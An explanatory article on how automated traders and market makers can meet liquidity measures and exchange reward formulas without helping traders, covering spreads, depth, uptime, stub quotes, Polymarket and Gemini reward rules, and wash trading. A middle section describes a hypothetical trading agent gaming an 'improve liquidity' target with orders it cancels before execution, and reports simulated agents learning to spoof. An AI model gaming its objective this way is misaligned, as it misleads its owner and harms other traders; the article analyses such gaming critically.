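# How automated traders can meet liquidity targets without improving liquidity

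## What is liquidity, and how can its measures improve while trading gets dearer?

Liquidity is the ability to buy or sell a given amount of something quickly, at a price close to the current market price. Someone who holds shares in a large company can usually sell a thousand of them within a second for very nearly the quoted price, but the owner of an obscure crypto token often can't do the same. Traders prefer markets where trading is cheap, so exchanges compete on liquidity, and many pay trading firms to supply it. Issuers of crypto tokens also pay firms to supply liquidity for their own tokens. These firms mostly trade through computer programs that place and withdraw offers many times a second.

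Liquidity is hard to pay for because nobody can observe it directly. Contracts, exchange rules and firms' instructions to their own programs therefore refer to things a computer can record: the gap between buying and selling prices, the number of shares on offer, how long the offers stay up, and the amount traded. An automated trader can improve these figures while the people who come to trade gain nothing or pay more than before. How this happens depends on the mechanics of the market and on what each figure doesn't measure.

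### The order book and the market maker's risk

Most electronic exchanges keep an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), sorted by price. An imaginary stock might have asks for 500 shares at $10.02, 500 at $10.03 and 1,000 at $10.05, and bids for the same quantities at $9.98, $9.97 and $9.95. The midpoint between the best bid and the best ask is $10.00.

A trader who sends a limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price he will accept. If nobody in the book will trade at that price, the order waits there. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once against the best prices available. Here a market order to buy 1,000 shares takes the 500 at $10.02 and then the 500 at $10.03, so the buyer pays an average of 2.5 cents a share above the midpoint, or $25 in all. The trader whose order was waiting is the maker, and the trader whose incoming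 order traded against it is the taker.

A market maker is a trader who keeps both buy and sell offers open in the order book, usually to earn the difference between their prices or a payment for keeping them open. If all goes well, he buys at $9.98, sells at $10.02 and keeps 4 cents a share. But the seller and the buyer rarely arrive together, and in between he holds shares whose price may fall, which is called inventory risk. He also faces takers who know more than he does. Suppose he sells at $10.02 to someone who has just learned that the company won a large contract, and a minute later the shares are worth $10.05. He has lost 3 cents a share, and he will lose again each time such a person turns up, because informed traders buy before good news and sell before bad. This is called adverse selection. *The Empirical Analysis of Liquidity* (Holden, Jacobsen and Subrahmanyam, 2014), a survey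 of the field, lists both risks and the cost of processing orders as the reasons even a fully competitive market maker must charge something.

The informed trader doesn't need secret information, only to react faster than the maker can update a price. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) models the spread that a maker needs to break even against traders who pick off outdated quotes. In this model, the spread depends on how long the quote stays binding while the price elsewhere moves, and on how well the maker can keep informed traders away. Feng, Bhat and Las Marias (2019), in *Liquidity Mining*, a paper promoting a reward scheme by the market-making software project Hummingbot, describe the maker's quotes as free options for everyone else. An option is worth more when it covers more shares, at a better price, for longer. The quotes takers want most therefore cost a maker the most to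 offer, and a maker who can collect the same reward for a less exposed quote has a reason to offer that one.

### What a liquid market is for

Holden and colleagues define liquidity as the ability to trade a significant quantity at a low cost in a short time. *Realized Illiquidity* uses a similar definition from a textbook by Foucault and co-authors, in which liquidity is the ability to execute an order quickly and at a price close to the security's consensus value. Both definitions describe what a taker gets, without mentioning the quotes on the screen.

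Quantity, cost and time can change separately. The economist Albert Kyle split liquidity in 1985 into tightness, depth and resiliency. *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders* (2016) describes tightness as the cost of getting into and out of a position over a short period, depth as the order flow needed to move the price by a given amount, and resiliency as how quickly prices recover from a shock that carried no information. Later writers have not combined these into one number. Adler, in *The New Field of Liquidity and Financial Frictions*, reports that economics has no agreed definition of liquidity, partly because the word is also used for things other than the ease of trading a security. Yakov Amihud, whose own measure is discussed below, doubted that any single measure could capture every aspect of illiquidity.

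### Spreads

The quoted spread is the simplest measure and the most common.

Quoted spread = best ask − best bid

In the imaginary stock the spread is 4 cents. Researchers usually express it as a percentage, so that they can compare cheap and expensive stocks, and average it over the day, weighting each quote by how long it stood. It measures the cost of buying and immediately selling again for someone who trades no more than the best prices can absorb. It doesn't measure the cost of larger trades, since an ask for one share at $10.01 narrows the spread as much as an ask for ten thousand. The best price may also hold only a small part of the order book. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied Polymarket, where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events. In the median market of 546, the best price held 13.7% of the quantity on display at the ten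 best prices, and in a tenth of the markets it held 3.3% or less. Weighting by time is also a weakness, because a quiet hour with no customers counts sixty times as much as the minute in which everybody wants to sell.

The effective spread starts from actual trades.

Effective spread = 2 × D × (P − M)

P is the price of the trade, M is the midpoint at that moment, and D is +1 if the taker bought and −1 if the taker sold. Doubling converts the cost of one trade into the cost of a round trip. The buyer of 1,000 shares paid $10.025 on average, so his effective spread is 5 cents, compared with a quoted spread of 4 cents. A marketplace can make this cost its objective. *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (2026) uses a similar measure, the quantity-weighted average distance between each customer's price and the reference price over the calmer periods. The paper describes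 this as a choice of objective and doesn't claim that it measures welfare.

It is a much better measure than the quoted spread, though a customer who looks at a bad book and gives up leaves no trade behind and so never enters the average. Large orders cause a further problem, because traders commonly cut them into pieces. Say a fund decides to buy when the midpoint is $10.00. It gets 500 shares at $10.02, its own buying pushes the midpoint to $10.03, and it gets the other 500 at $10.05. Each piece traded 2 cents from the midpoint of its moment, so the effective spread is 4 cents both times. Measured from where the fund started, though, it paid 3.5 cents a share. Implementation shortfall, which Holden and colleagues take from a 1988 paper by André Perold, captures this by fixing the benchmark at the moment of decision:

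Implementation shortfall = Σ xₖ(pₖ − m) + (X − Σ xₖ)(p′ − m)

Here m is the midpoint when the fund decided to buy, xₖ and pₖ are the size and price of the kth purchase, X is the quantity the fund wanted, and p′ is the last price of the day. The second term is the cost of not getting all the shares it wanted.

Calculating the effective spread also requires D, and market data don't always record who the taker was. When Dubach inferred direction from changes in Polymarket's book, he was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using the correct directions from the blockchain changed the sign of the effective half-spread in 67% of the comparable markets in one week and 50% in another. His follow-up study found that the exchange's own trade messages label direction correctly, so the problem was in what his archive had kept. Even so, a target based on effective spreads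 depends on accurate trade records.

The same formula splits into what the maker keeps and what he loses:

Effective spread = price impact + realised spread

Price impact is twice the midpoint's movement in the taker's direction over some interval after the trade. Most studies have used five minutes, which Holden and colleagues consider too long for today's markets. For the maker who sold at $10.02 before the good news, the effective spread was 4 cents and the price impact was 10 cents, leaving a realised spread of minus 6 cents. The taker paid the same 4 cents as anyone else would have, and the maker lost money on the trade.

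### Depth and recovery

Depth is the quantity on offer within a stated distance of the midpoint. Researchers often average the two sides:

Depth within d = (asks priced up to M + d, plus bids priced down to M − d) ÷ 2

The imaginary stock has a depth of 500 shares when d is 2 cents and 2,000 when d is 5 cents, so the result depends heavily on the distance chosen. Depth misses hidden orders, which some exchanges allow, and includes orders that will be gone before anyone can trade with them. It also gives equal weight to shares at $10.02 and $10.05, though the 3-cent difference matters to a buyer.

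Feng and colleagues prefer to compute what an order of a fixed size would cost if it swept through the book:

Slippage = (1/v) × Σ |aᵢ − M| × vᵢ

The order takes vᵢ shares at each price aᵢ until it has bought v in total. This calculation gave the 2.5 cents earlier. It combines price with quantity, but it too assumes that the displayed shares can be bought at the displayed prices.

Depth, sweep costs and spreads can disagree in a real market even when there is no sign of anyone gaming them. On the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, a trader can announce a large order that the exchange then executes in slices over time. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (June 2026) found that while these orders were being executed, displayed depth rose and the cost of sweeping a fixed amount fell, yet the quoted spread widened. Anyone watching only the spread would have concluded that liquidity had worsened.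 Bigger announced orders drew more displayed depth but no bigger saving in cost; if anything, the saving shrank. The depth results need more caution than the sweep costs because the study counts depth within five times the quoted spread. If that band moves with the current spread, a wider spread will bring more orders into the count even if nobody adds any.

For speed of recovery, researchers pick one of the measures above, call it L, and estimate how fast it returns to normal after a disturbance:

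Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁ = κ(θ − Lₜ₋₁) + noise

The long-run average is θ, and κ is the share of the gap that closes in each period. With κ at 0.5 per minute, a spread that has jumped from its average of 4 cents to 12 should fall to about 8 after one minute and 6 after two. This estimate applies only to the liquidity measure used to calculate it. A tiny order can restore the spread at once, while the depth behind it takes an hour to recover. A market that returns quickly to a poor average will also score well. *Designating market maker behaviour in Limit Order Book markets* (2015) therefore defines resilience relative to a chosen measure and threshold.

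### Volume, price moves per dollar, and uptime

Volume is the sum of the quantities traded in a period. People read it as a sign of liquidity because busy markets usually are liquid, and across stocks the relation does hold on average. But volume contains no price, and it counts the same share again each time it changes hands. (It also counts wash trades, in which one person stands on both sides.)

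Trading volume can be high while liquidity is low, even without fakery. On 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell more than 5% in under five minutes. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reproduces the executive summary of a report on the fall by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 14 seconds near the bottom, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing the same positions among themselves. The waiting bids had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The staffs concluded that, especially in volatile times, "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

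Amihud (2002), in *Illiquidity and stock returns*, put volume to better use by dividing the price movement by it:

ILLIQ = (1/N) × Σ |Rₜ| ÷ Vₜ

Rₜ is the stock's return on day t, Vₜ is the dollar volume that day, and N is the number of days. If a stock moves 2% on a day when $10 million changes hands, that day contributes 0.2% per million dollars. The measure became popular because it needs only daily data, which exist for most markets over long periods. Amihud called it coarser and less accurate than measures built from individual trades. Two of these finer measures, one of price impact and one of fixed trading cost, together explained 30% of its variation across stocks.

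Amihud's measure, ILLIQ, also reflects news, because prices move on information whether or not anybody trades. Barardehi, Bernhardt and colleagues (2019), in *The Night and Day of Amihud's (2002) Liquidity Measure*, point out that the usual version divides a return that includes the overnight price change by volume from the trading day alone. Leaving the night out doubled their estimate of the extra return that investors receive for holding illiquid stocks. Lou and Shu (2016), in *Price Impact or Trading Volume*, argue that the measure predicts returns through its volume component, because of mispricing and not illiquidity. Amihud and Joonki Noh replied in 2021 that this leaves out how price moves and volume vary together, according to the summary in *Illiquidity and Cost of Capital*. For anyone setting a target, this dispute matters less than the fact that ILLIQ halves when reported volume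 doubles through trades that don't move the price.

Uptime is the share of a period during which a market maker has qualifying offers in the book:

Uptime = time with qualifying offers ÷ total time

The ratio's usefulness depends on the minimum size and maximum spread that the contract sets for a "qualifying" quote. Even when these conditions are good, the ratio counts all minutes equally. Feng and colleagues note that a maker with a 90% obligation can stay away during the worst 10% of the month. On a crypto exchange that never closes, that is 72 hours in a 30-day month, and those are the hours when a buyer of liquidity most wants it. If the conditions on price are loose, quotes far from the market can qualify. In the crash of May 2010, some sellers' orders met stub quotes, which market makers had placed far from the market to satisfy a duty to quote continuously, and shares changed hands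 at a penny.

### The same book after an agent improves it

Suppose the owner of an automated trading agent tells it to "improve liquidity" in the imaginary stock, and judges it by the quoted spread and the displayed depth. The agent offers 100 shares at $10.01 and 5,000 at $10.05, and places matching orders on the bid side. It cancels the 5,000 as soon as buying reaches $10.03. Suppose also that the agent has undercut a maker who was offering 500 shares at $10.02, and that this maker leaves.

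| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Asks on display up to $10.05 | 2,000 shares | 6,600 shares |
| Asks that a large buyer can actually reach | 2,000 shares | 1,600 shares |
| Cost above midpoint, buying 100 shares | 2 cents each | 1 cent each |
| Cost above midpoint, buying 1,000 shares | 2.5 cents each | 3.6 cents each |

The buyer of 1,000 shares now gets 100 at $10.01, 500 at $10.03 and 400 at $10.05. The average cost above $10.00 is (100 × 1 + 500 × 3 + 400 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or 3.6 cents a share. This is 44% more than before, even though the spread has halved and the displayed depth has more than tripled.

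This buyer pays more only because of the assumption that the maker at $10.02 leaves. Had he stayed, the 1,000 shares would have cost 2.3 cents each above the midpoint, slightly less than at the start. He might plausibly leave because small orders now stop at the agent's 100 shares, so he trades only with people who want more than that, and large orders are more likely to come from informed traders. But he might equally match the new price or wait. We would need data to know how often undercut makers leave.

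The vanishing 5,000 shares cost this buyer nothing, because the 1,000 shares that were at $10.05 all along are enough for him. But a buyer of 2,000 shares, who could once have filled his whole order at an average of 3.75 cents above the midpoint, can now buy only 1,600. The vanishing shares may also mislead people who judge supply from the order book. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they execute is called spoofing, and it has its own research literature and body of law.

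Traders who buy fewer than 200 shares pay less than before, while those who buy more than 200 pay more. If most customers in this stock were small savers, the agent's owner could sincerely argue that liquidity had improved. The measures can't settle whether it did, because nobody specified whose trades, or what size of trade, "liquidity" was meant to cover.

### Gaming a measure, and merely following it

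Computer scientists call what the agent did specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face with far less effort than stacking. The arm was controlled by a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest numerical reward. In such agents, specification gaming is also called reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective rather than the learning method. They add that a better learner makes the problem worse, because it can find intricate solutions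 that a weaker one would miss.

Goodhart's law comes from a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in the 1970s, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law concerns the relation between a proxy, such as the quoted spread, and the thing people want. As long as nobody earns anything for narrowing the spread itself, a narrow spread mostly reflects market makers' willingness to trade. Once makers are paid for narrow spreads, some of those spreads will reflect the payment instead. This can happen without any trickery, because makers direct their effort toward what they are paid to do.

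The agent in the example engages in a narrower kind of specification gaming, described here as ambiguity exploitation. When a word or measure has several readings, the agent meets the one that is easiest to satisfy. The robot arm had one exact formula, but "improve liquidity" could mean a narrower spread, more shares on display, or a lower cost for an order of 100 shares, or of 1,000. The agent meets the easy readings by displaying 100 shares at $10.01, which expose it to very little loss, and 5,000 at $10.05, which it withdraws before anybody can take them. Ambiguity exploitation is only a description, not an established term in finance or law.

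A programmer who knows which figures the exchange pays for may game them deliberately by writing a rule that cancels the 5,000 shares at $10.03. A learning agent may also arrive at this rule without anyone writing it, because orders cancelled before they could trade scored better in training than orders that traded. Wei Jiang, a finance professor at Emory University, writes in *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, that agents in simulation studies have learned to place orders and quickly cancel them because this moved prices in their favour, although nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone.

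A program can also cause harm by doing exactly what its owner asked, without exploiting anything, if the target is poor. In the crash of May 2010, a mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The group was in effect using volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. When high-frequency traders bought the contracts and began to resell them to one another, volume rose, and the algorithm sold faster into a market that had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. It finished in 20 minutes. The same group had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The algorithm wasn't the only cause of the crash. Waiting bids in the futures had already fallen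 by 55% that day before it started, and by the time trading paused at 2:45 it had sold 35,000 contracts, while all sellers of its kind together had sold more than 80,000. But the algorithm's fault lay in the 9% target, and an investigator would have found no trick in it.

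## How can market makers earn quoting rewards without offering useful prices?

At the time of the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges required their registered market makers to keep both a bid and an ask in the book, but in practice almost any price would do. The crash exposed that market makers were meeting this duty with prices at which they never meant to trade. Exchanges still require market makers to quote, and many now also pay for orders that wait in the book. Market makers can satisfy the rules in both cases with orders that are of little use to the people who come to trade.

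### Stub quotes

The stub quotes that some sellers' orders reached that day were enough to satisfy this duty because they supplied both a bid and an ask. The SEC (2010) gave as examples an order to buy a stock at a penny and an offer to sell it at $100,000. According to a passage of the regulators' staff report reproduced by the website TraderPlanet, exchanges sometimes posted these quotes on the makers' behalf, and the quotes stayed up even when the maker had withdrawn from active trading.

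A stub quote normally does no harm, because orders fill at better prices first. On 6 May, the better prices disappeared in some stocks and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade like stocks). Market orders to sell then traded at the stub bids, and some market orders to buy traded at asks of $100,000.

About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60% away, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchanges cancelled these trades, and the SEC later wrote that stub quotes accounted for "a significant proportion" of them. Exchange officials had agreed on the 60% threshold as the markets closed, according to an early SEC account, so sales at half price were not cancelled.

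In November 2010 the SEC approved exchange and FINRA rules that require market makers to quote within a set percentage of the best prices. The permitted distance ranges from 8% to 30%, depending on several criteria (Langton, 2010, *SEC approves new rule blocking market maker 'stub quotes'*). The market may then move a further 1.5% away from the quote before the market maker has to replace it (The TRADE, 2010).

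In the imaginary stock from the previous section, with a best bid of $9.98 and a best ask of $10.02, the narrowest band still lets a maker bid $9.18 and ask $10.82. A buyer at that ask would pay 82 cents above the midpoint, compared with 2 cents at the best ask. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said the purpose was to reduce the risk of trades at irrational prices, and an 8% limit does that far better than no limit. But a maker who doesn't want to trade can still post quotes too far from the best prices to be filled, though at less absurd prices than before.

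### Missing the worst minutes

A market maker required to quote 90% of the time can also choose which 10% to miss. On a US stock exchange, which is open for 390 minutes a day, that is 39 minutes.

A market maker might earn $10 in each of 351 calm minutes and lose $100 in each of 39 volatile ones. If he quotes all day, he loses $390. If he skips 39 minutes at random, he can expect to lose about $351. If he skips the 39 volatile minutes, he makes $3,510. His uptime is 90% in both of the last two cases, so whoever pays him can't tell from that figure whether he avoided the volatile minutes.

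A market maker can't know in advance exactly which minutes will be worst, but he knows when a central bank will announce its decision, and his program can cancel all his quotes within a fraction of a second of the first sharp move. If the contract measures uptime over a month, he can also save up his allowed absences. Over 21 trading days they total 819 minutes, enough to sit out two entire sessions.

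Feng and colleagues connect this choice of absences to the reason for paying market makers. They quote the economists Kumar Venkataraman and Andrew Waisburd, who see the purpose of a maker's obligations as requiring him to offer liquidity when other traders wouldn't find it profitable. A maker who times his absences well can avoid doing this and still be paid.

Studies of real contracts have found better results than the argument suggests. On the Paris stock exchange, Venkataraman and Waisburd found that shares of companies that hired a market maker rose 4.9% more than expected. In Oslo, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found that such contracts improved liquidity, most of all for small, rarely traded stocks, and reduced the risk that it would disappear. So some makers evidently do more than the minimum. A company chooses one or two specific makers and can decline to renew their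 contracts, which may give them a stronger reason to quote useful prices than the uptime clause does.

Nasdaq tried a standardised version for ETFs in 2013, the Market Quality Program. Feng and colleagues report that a maker received $35,000 to $70,000 a year for posting at least 2,500 shares on each side, within 2% of the best prices in the country, at least 90% of the time. For an ETF quoted at $49.99 and $50.01, orders at $48.99 and $51.01 would qualify. On a calm day, hardly anyone would trade with an order a dollar from the market. Such an order would be extremely valuable in a crash, but the 10% allowance lets the maker be absent then. The loose distance and uptime requirements are therefore worse together than either would be alone.

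Nasdaq closed the programme in 2018 for lack of interest, after trying to make it more attractive to market makers. This is some evidence that makers didn't see easy money in it, although the fee may just have been too small to bother with.

Whoever pays a market maker also has to check that it did what it promised. A maker may place and cancel orders several times a second on several exchanges, and many issuers lack both the data to track this and the staff to analyse it. Feng and colleagues report that some issuers have to rely on the market makers' own figures.

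### Paying by the snapshot

Hummingbot's scheme replaces the monthly test with frequent pictures of the order book, taken at irregular intervals so that a maker can't appear only for the camera. Each snapshot carries the same fixed sum, which the makers present at that moment divide among themselves. Each share on offer gets a weight that falls with its distance from the midpoint:

Weight = e^(−2s/S) for s up to S, and zero beyond

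Here s is the order's distance from the midpoint, and S is the greatest distance at which the buyer of liquidity will pay. A share at the midpoint has a weight of 1, and one at distance S has a weight of about 0.14. A maker's payment is the total payment for the snapshot multiplied by that maker's fraction of the total weight.

This makes it more expensive for a maker to stop quoting. Feng and colleagues' example budget of $4,383 a month comes to 10 cents a minute. If ten equal makers share that and nine leave, the tenth collects the whole 10 cents instead of 1 cent. That is the most a maker can collect in a minute, however risky quoting becomes, so nobody who expects to lose even a dollar by staying will stay for the reward.

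In a simulation of the scheme covering a year of minutes, with 40, 60 or 80 makers, large orders traded at better prices when there were more makers. The simulation can't show whether the scheme stops makers from quoting only in good minutes. Each simulated maker took part in a random 80% of the minutes, so it couldn't avoid the bad ones. It also had no reason to, because the calculation of returns ignored profits and losses from trading.

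An exchange can offer larger rewards for quoting during dangerous minutes if it knows when they will come, as it does with a scheduled game but not with a market crash. For the US college basketball tournament of March 2026, Polymarket offered rewards on the main market for each game at a rate of $7,500 a day during the 48 hours before the start and $60,000 a day (about $42 a minute) while the game was on.

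### Polymarket's formula, step by step

Polymarket adapted its reward scheme from one run by dYdX, a crypto derivatives exchange. Its changes included a separate reward pool for each market, a different weighting by distance, and no requirement to lock up tokens (Polymarket, 2023). The formula also had to account for Polymarket's paired contracts. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "No" share pays $1 if it doesn't, so a bid of 49 cents for Yes is equivalent to an ask of 51 cents for No, and the formula counts them on the same side.

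The current version appears in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*. Each market has a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint, v. An order at distance s earns, for each share,

Score per share = ((v − s) ÷ v)²

and live games can carry an additional multiplier. With v at 3 cents, a share 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44, a share 2 cents away scores 0.11, and a share 3 cents away scores nothing.

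Polymarket then adds up the scores of all the maker's shares on each side of the book, and takes the smaller of the two sums:

Maker's score = min(score of one side, score of the other)

A maker who offers many shares on one side and almost none on the other gets almost no credit, unless the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents. In that range, the maker gets credit for the weaker side or a third of the stronger side, whichever is more, so 300 shares on one side earn as much as 100 on each.

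Next, Polymarket divides the maker's score by the total for all makers, once a minute at a random moment, up to 1,440 times a day. It adds up the maker's results for the day and pays him the corresponding part of the market's daily pool.

Polymarket now divides each maker's score by the total for that minute before adding up the day, which is an improvement on its 2023 version. That version added up the raw scores over a week and multiplied the sum by the maker's uptime. A maker who missed a tenth of the samples lost nearly a fifth of the reward, because the absence lowered both factors. But a maker who stayed while everyone else left earned no more for that minute than for any other. Under the current version, as in Hummingbot's scheme, that maker earns the whole reward for the minute, which is 7 cents if the pool is $100 a day.

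Suppose a market has a midpoint of 50 cents, a maximum distance of 3 cents, a reward pool of $100 and two makers who leave their orders up all day.

| | First maker | Second maker |
|---|---|---|
| Orders on each side | 100 shares, 1 cent from the midpoint | 1,000 shares, 2 cents from the midpoint |
| Score per share | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Score | 44.4 | 111.1 |
| Reward | $28.57 | $71.43 |

Someone who wants 50 shares buys them from the first maker at 51 cents, and would pay the same price if the second maker weren't there. The second maker takes 71% of the reward money without benefiting this customer.

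Polymarket's own worked example from 2023 has the same outcome, though Polymarket doesn't point this out. In a market with a midpoint of 35 cents, user B bids 34 cents for 50 shares and asks 36 cents for 100. User A's orders are all at least 3 cents from the midpoint, but they are larger. The largest one that counts toward the rewards, 700 shares at 4 cents from the midpoint, provides most of his score on that side. User A receives 43.42 of the 75 reward tokens, and user B, who sets the best price on both sides, receives 31.58.

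The quadratic weighting strongly favours close orders. The second maker gets a quarter as much per share as the first. He also ties up about $960, compared with the first maker's $98, so he earns 7 cents of reward per dollar instead of 29 cents. A maker short of money would do better by quoting close to the midpoint, but one with plenty of money can offset the lower reward per share by quoting more shares. His orders are protected as long as customers trade 100 shares or fewer.

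That protection disappears when news arrives. If a team scores and the fair price of Yes jumps to 70 cents, a fast trader will buy the first maker's 100 shares at 51 cents and then the second maker's 1,000 at 52. The second maker loses $180, more than twice what he earned for the day, unless he cancels his order in time. A maker whose program is fast enough to do that can collect the reward for offering 1,000 shares while taking much less risk than the offer implies, because the formula measures only whether the shares were there when Polymarket checked.

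### What a large customer gets

The second maker is much more useful to a customer who wants 1,000 shares. The customer buys 100 at 51 cents and 900 at 52, for an average of 51.9. Without the second maker, he could buy only 100. If the exchange wants to attract customers like this one, it makes sense for the second maker to receive most of the $100.

The weighting determines how much extra size makes up for quoting further away. In the example, four shares at 2 cents earn as much as one share at 1 cent, so the second maker could have earned the same score with 250 shares at the closer distance. A customer buying 300 shares would then have paid 51 cents a share instead of an average of about 51.7, but the customer who wanted 1,000 shares could have bought only 350. Under Hummingbot's curve, about two shares at 2 cents earn as much as one at 1 cent, which would give the second maker 84% of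 the pool. No weighting is right for every customer, and an exchange can choose one sensibly only if it knows how large its customers' orders are, including the orders they gave up on.

Some evidence suggests that rewards can buy real depth. On 17 February 2026, a sponsor added about $70,000 in rewards to a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, an analysis by the data company Telonex, compares the week before with the three days after. The quoted spread stayed at a tenth of a cent, the smallest step the exchange allows. The quantity at the best price rose to 23.5 times its earlier level, and the quantity across the best 25 prices rose to 15 times. The displayed orders could have filled a $100,000 purchase of Yes in only 4.3% of snapshots before the rewards and in all of them afterwards.

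Depth jumped within minutes of the sponsor's payment, so it is hard to attribute the increase to anything else. However, the $100,000 purchases were hypothetical, and displayed orders might be withdrawn when a buyer of that size arrives. Telonex's figures on actual trades are more reassuring, with the quantity at the best price fully restored within 30 seconds of a large trade in 49.9% of cases, up from 27.3%. The number of active makers rose from 302 to 639, and the combined share of the five largest fell.

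It was also close to the easiest market in which to get such a result. As Telonex notes, no new data arrive about the Second Coming, so a maker there faces little adverse selection. The rewards would have had to compensate makers for much more of that risk in a market on a football match or a court ruling. Telonex also doesn't compare the $70,000 with what takers saved, so we can't tell from the study whether the money was well spent even in this market.

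Larger comparisons are hard to find. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) uses artificial data, generated to test its method, so its results are not evidence about real markets. In that data, effective spreads were 19% lower and depth was 32% greater where at least two of the three forms of liquidity support it considers, one of which is reward payments, were active. The arithmetic above shows what would be profitable, but not how many makers actually farm the rewards.

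### How exchanges patch the rules

Exchanges have kept changing their formulas, and the changes suggest what worried them. The crypto exchange Gemini limited the benefit of size by counting no more than 250 contracts per order in its *Liquidity Rewards Program* for prediction markets. If Polymarket had the same cap, the second maker in the example would score 27.8 instead of 111.1, and his reward would fall from $71 to $38. But the cap could hurt a customer who wants 1,000 shares, since a maker would get no credit for offering the other 750.

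Gemini also multiplied the score of a maker who quoted both sides by 1.5, and paid nothing to a maker who was present in fewer than half of the snapshots. It stated that orders earned rewards whether or not they executed. When only one side of the book had any orders, Gemini measured distance from the best price on that side, so it would apparently have measured a maker alone in the book against his own order. Gemini's worked example gave the two-sided bonus to a maker whose bid was 10.5 cents from the midpoint, although the rules on the same page excluded orders more than 10 cents away. An automated trader that learns from its payments will find out whether the exchange applies the rule or the example, however its owner read the page. Gemini paused the programme on 6 November 2026 to revise it.

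Polymarket requires orders in live sports markets to reach a minimum age before they can earn rewards. Once a game has begun, an incoming order that would trade at once has to wait for a short delay, which protects makers from people who see a goal a moment before they do. Without a minimum age, a maker could post an order and cancel it before anyone who had seen it could trade with it, and the order would earn a reward if the random sample fell in between. For the basketball tournament in March 2026, Polymarket required orders to stay in the book for at least 3.5 seconds before they counted. Under the current rule, an order in a live sports market must have waited as long as the delay that takers face, so it can't earn anything before a taker could fill it. Crypto and finance markets have a short delay too, but Polymarket exempts them from the minimum age and counts orders there as soon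 as they arrive.

The most elaborate rules were those for Polymarket's perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Until late November 2026, the exchange divided $75,000 a day equally among the active markets. Under Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* for perpetual futures, the makers in each market shared its pool in proportion to this score:

Score = (maker score)^0.35 × (liquidity score)^0.65 × uptime

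The liquidity score accounted for both distance from the midpoint and order size. Orders within 0.05% of the midpoint had a weight of 1, those up to 0.1% away a weight of 0.25, and those up to 0.2% away a weight of 0.1. In each band, only the first $100,000 on each side counted. A maker with $1 million on each side at a distance of 0.15% therefore scored the same as one with $10,000 on each side within 0.05%, because only $100,000 of the larger orders counted, at a weight of 0.1.

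The two sides were combined by a harmonic mean:

Snapshot score = 2 × bids × asks ÷ (bids + asks)

A market maker who scored 90 for bids and 10 for asks received a combined score of 18. An ordinary average would have been 50, and Polymarket's rule for event markets, which uses the lower of the two scores, would have given 10. The maker could never get more than 20 without improving the asks, however high the bid score rose.

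The maker score was the largest departure from the event markets because it required trades. To qualify, an account needed at least 1% of the trading volume that makers had supplied over the past seven days, so an account whose orders were never filled would earn nothing. Above this threshold, more volume raised the score only modestly. A maker with a 25% share scored 1.7 times as high as an otherwise equal maker with 1%, and any share above 25% added nothing. Polymarket didn't count trades between accounts it knew were linked.

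Even under this formula, a maker could largely withdraw in bad minutes and lose little of his score. A maker who quoted steadily but left the book for the worst tenth of the day lost a tenth of his score. If he instead left a token order on each side, just within 0.2% of the midpoint, he was present in every snapshot and kept his full uptime. His average liquidity still fell by about a tenth, but the formula raised it to the power of 0.65, so his score fell by less than 7%.

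Another weakness of the $100,000 limits was that they applied to each account, so a firm that quoted from three accounts could have three times as much counted. Polymarket announced new rules for 25 November 2026, and according to its list of changes, they are now in force. The exchange now sets a fixed daily sum for each market and scores all of a firm's accounts together. Firms had to declare every account they quote from. To be eligible, they need a sufficient share of makers' volume, enough dollars quoted on both sides, and enough uptime. Combined scoring removes the advantage of splitting orders among declared accounts, but it doesn't cover an undeclared account unless Polymarket links it to the firm.

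An exchange can avoid many of these problems by paying only for trades, so that participants earn nothing for unfilled orders. Polymarket's American exchange, Polymarket US, does this in the Standing Order Incentive Program described in its *Incentive Programs*. The exchange divides a weekly pool according to each participant's share of the premium, the money paid for contracts. It may announce higher rates in advance for illiquid or volatile periods. But two people can produce premium by trading with each other, so Polymarket US limits what participants can earn, partly to prevent coordinated trading.

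## How is trading volume manufactured?

One person with two accounts can produce as much trading volume as he can pay the fees for. Suppose he has $10,000 in cash in one account and $10,000 worth of a token in the other. He sells the tokens from one account to the other, sells them back, and repeats. Each of these wash trades adds $10,000 to the reported volume. After a hundred of them, the exchange reports $1 million in volume, and he still has what he started with, minus the fees.

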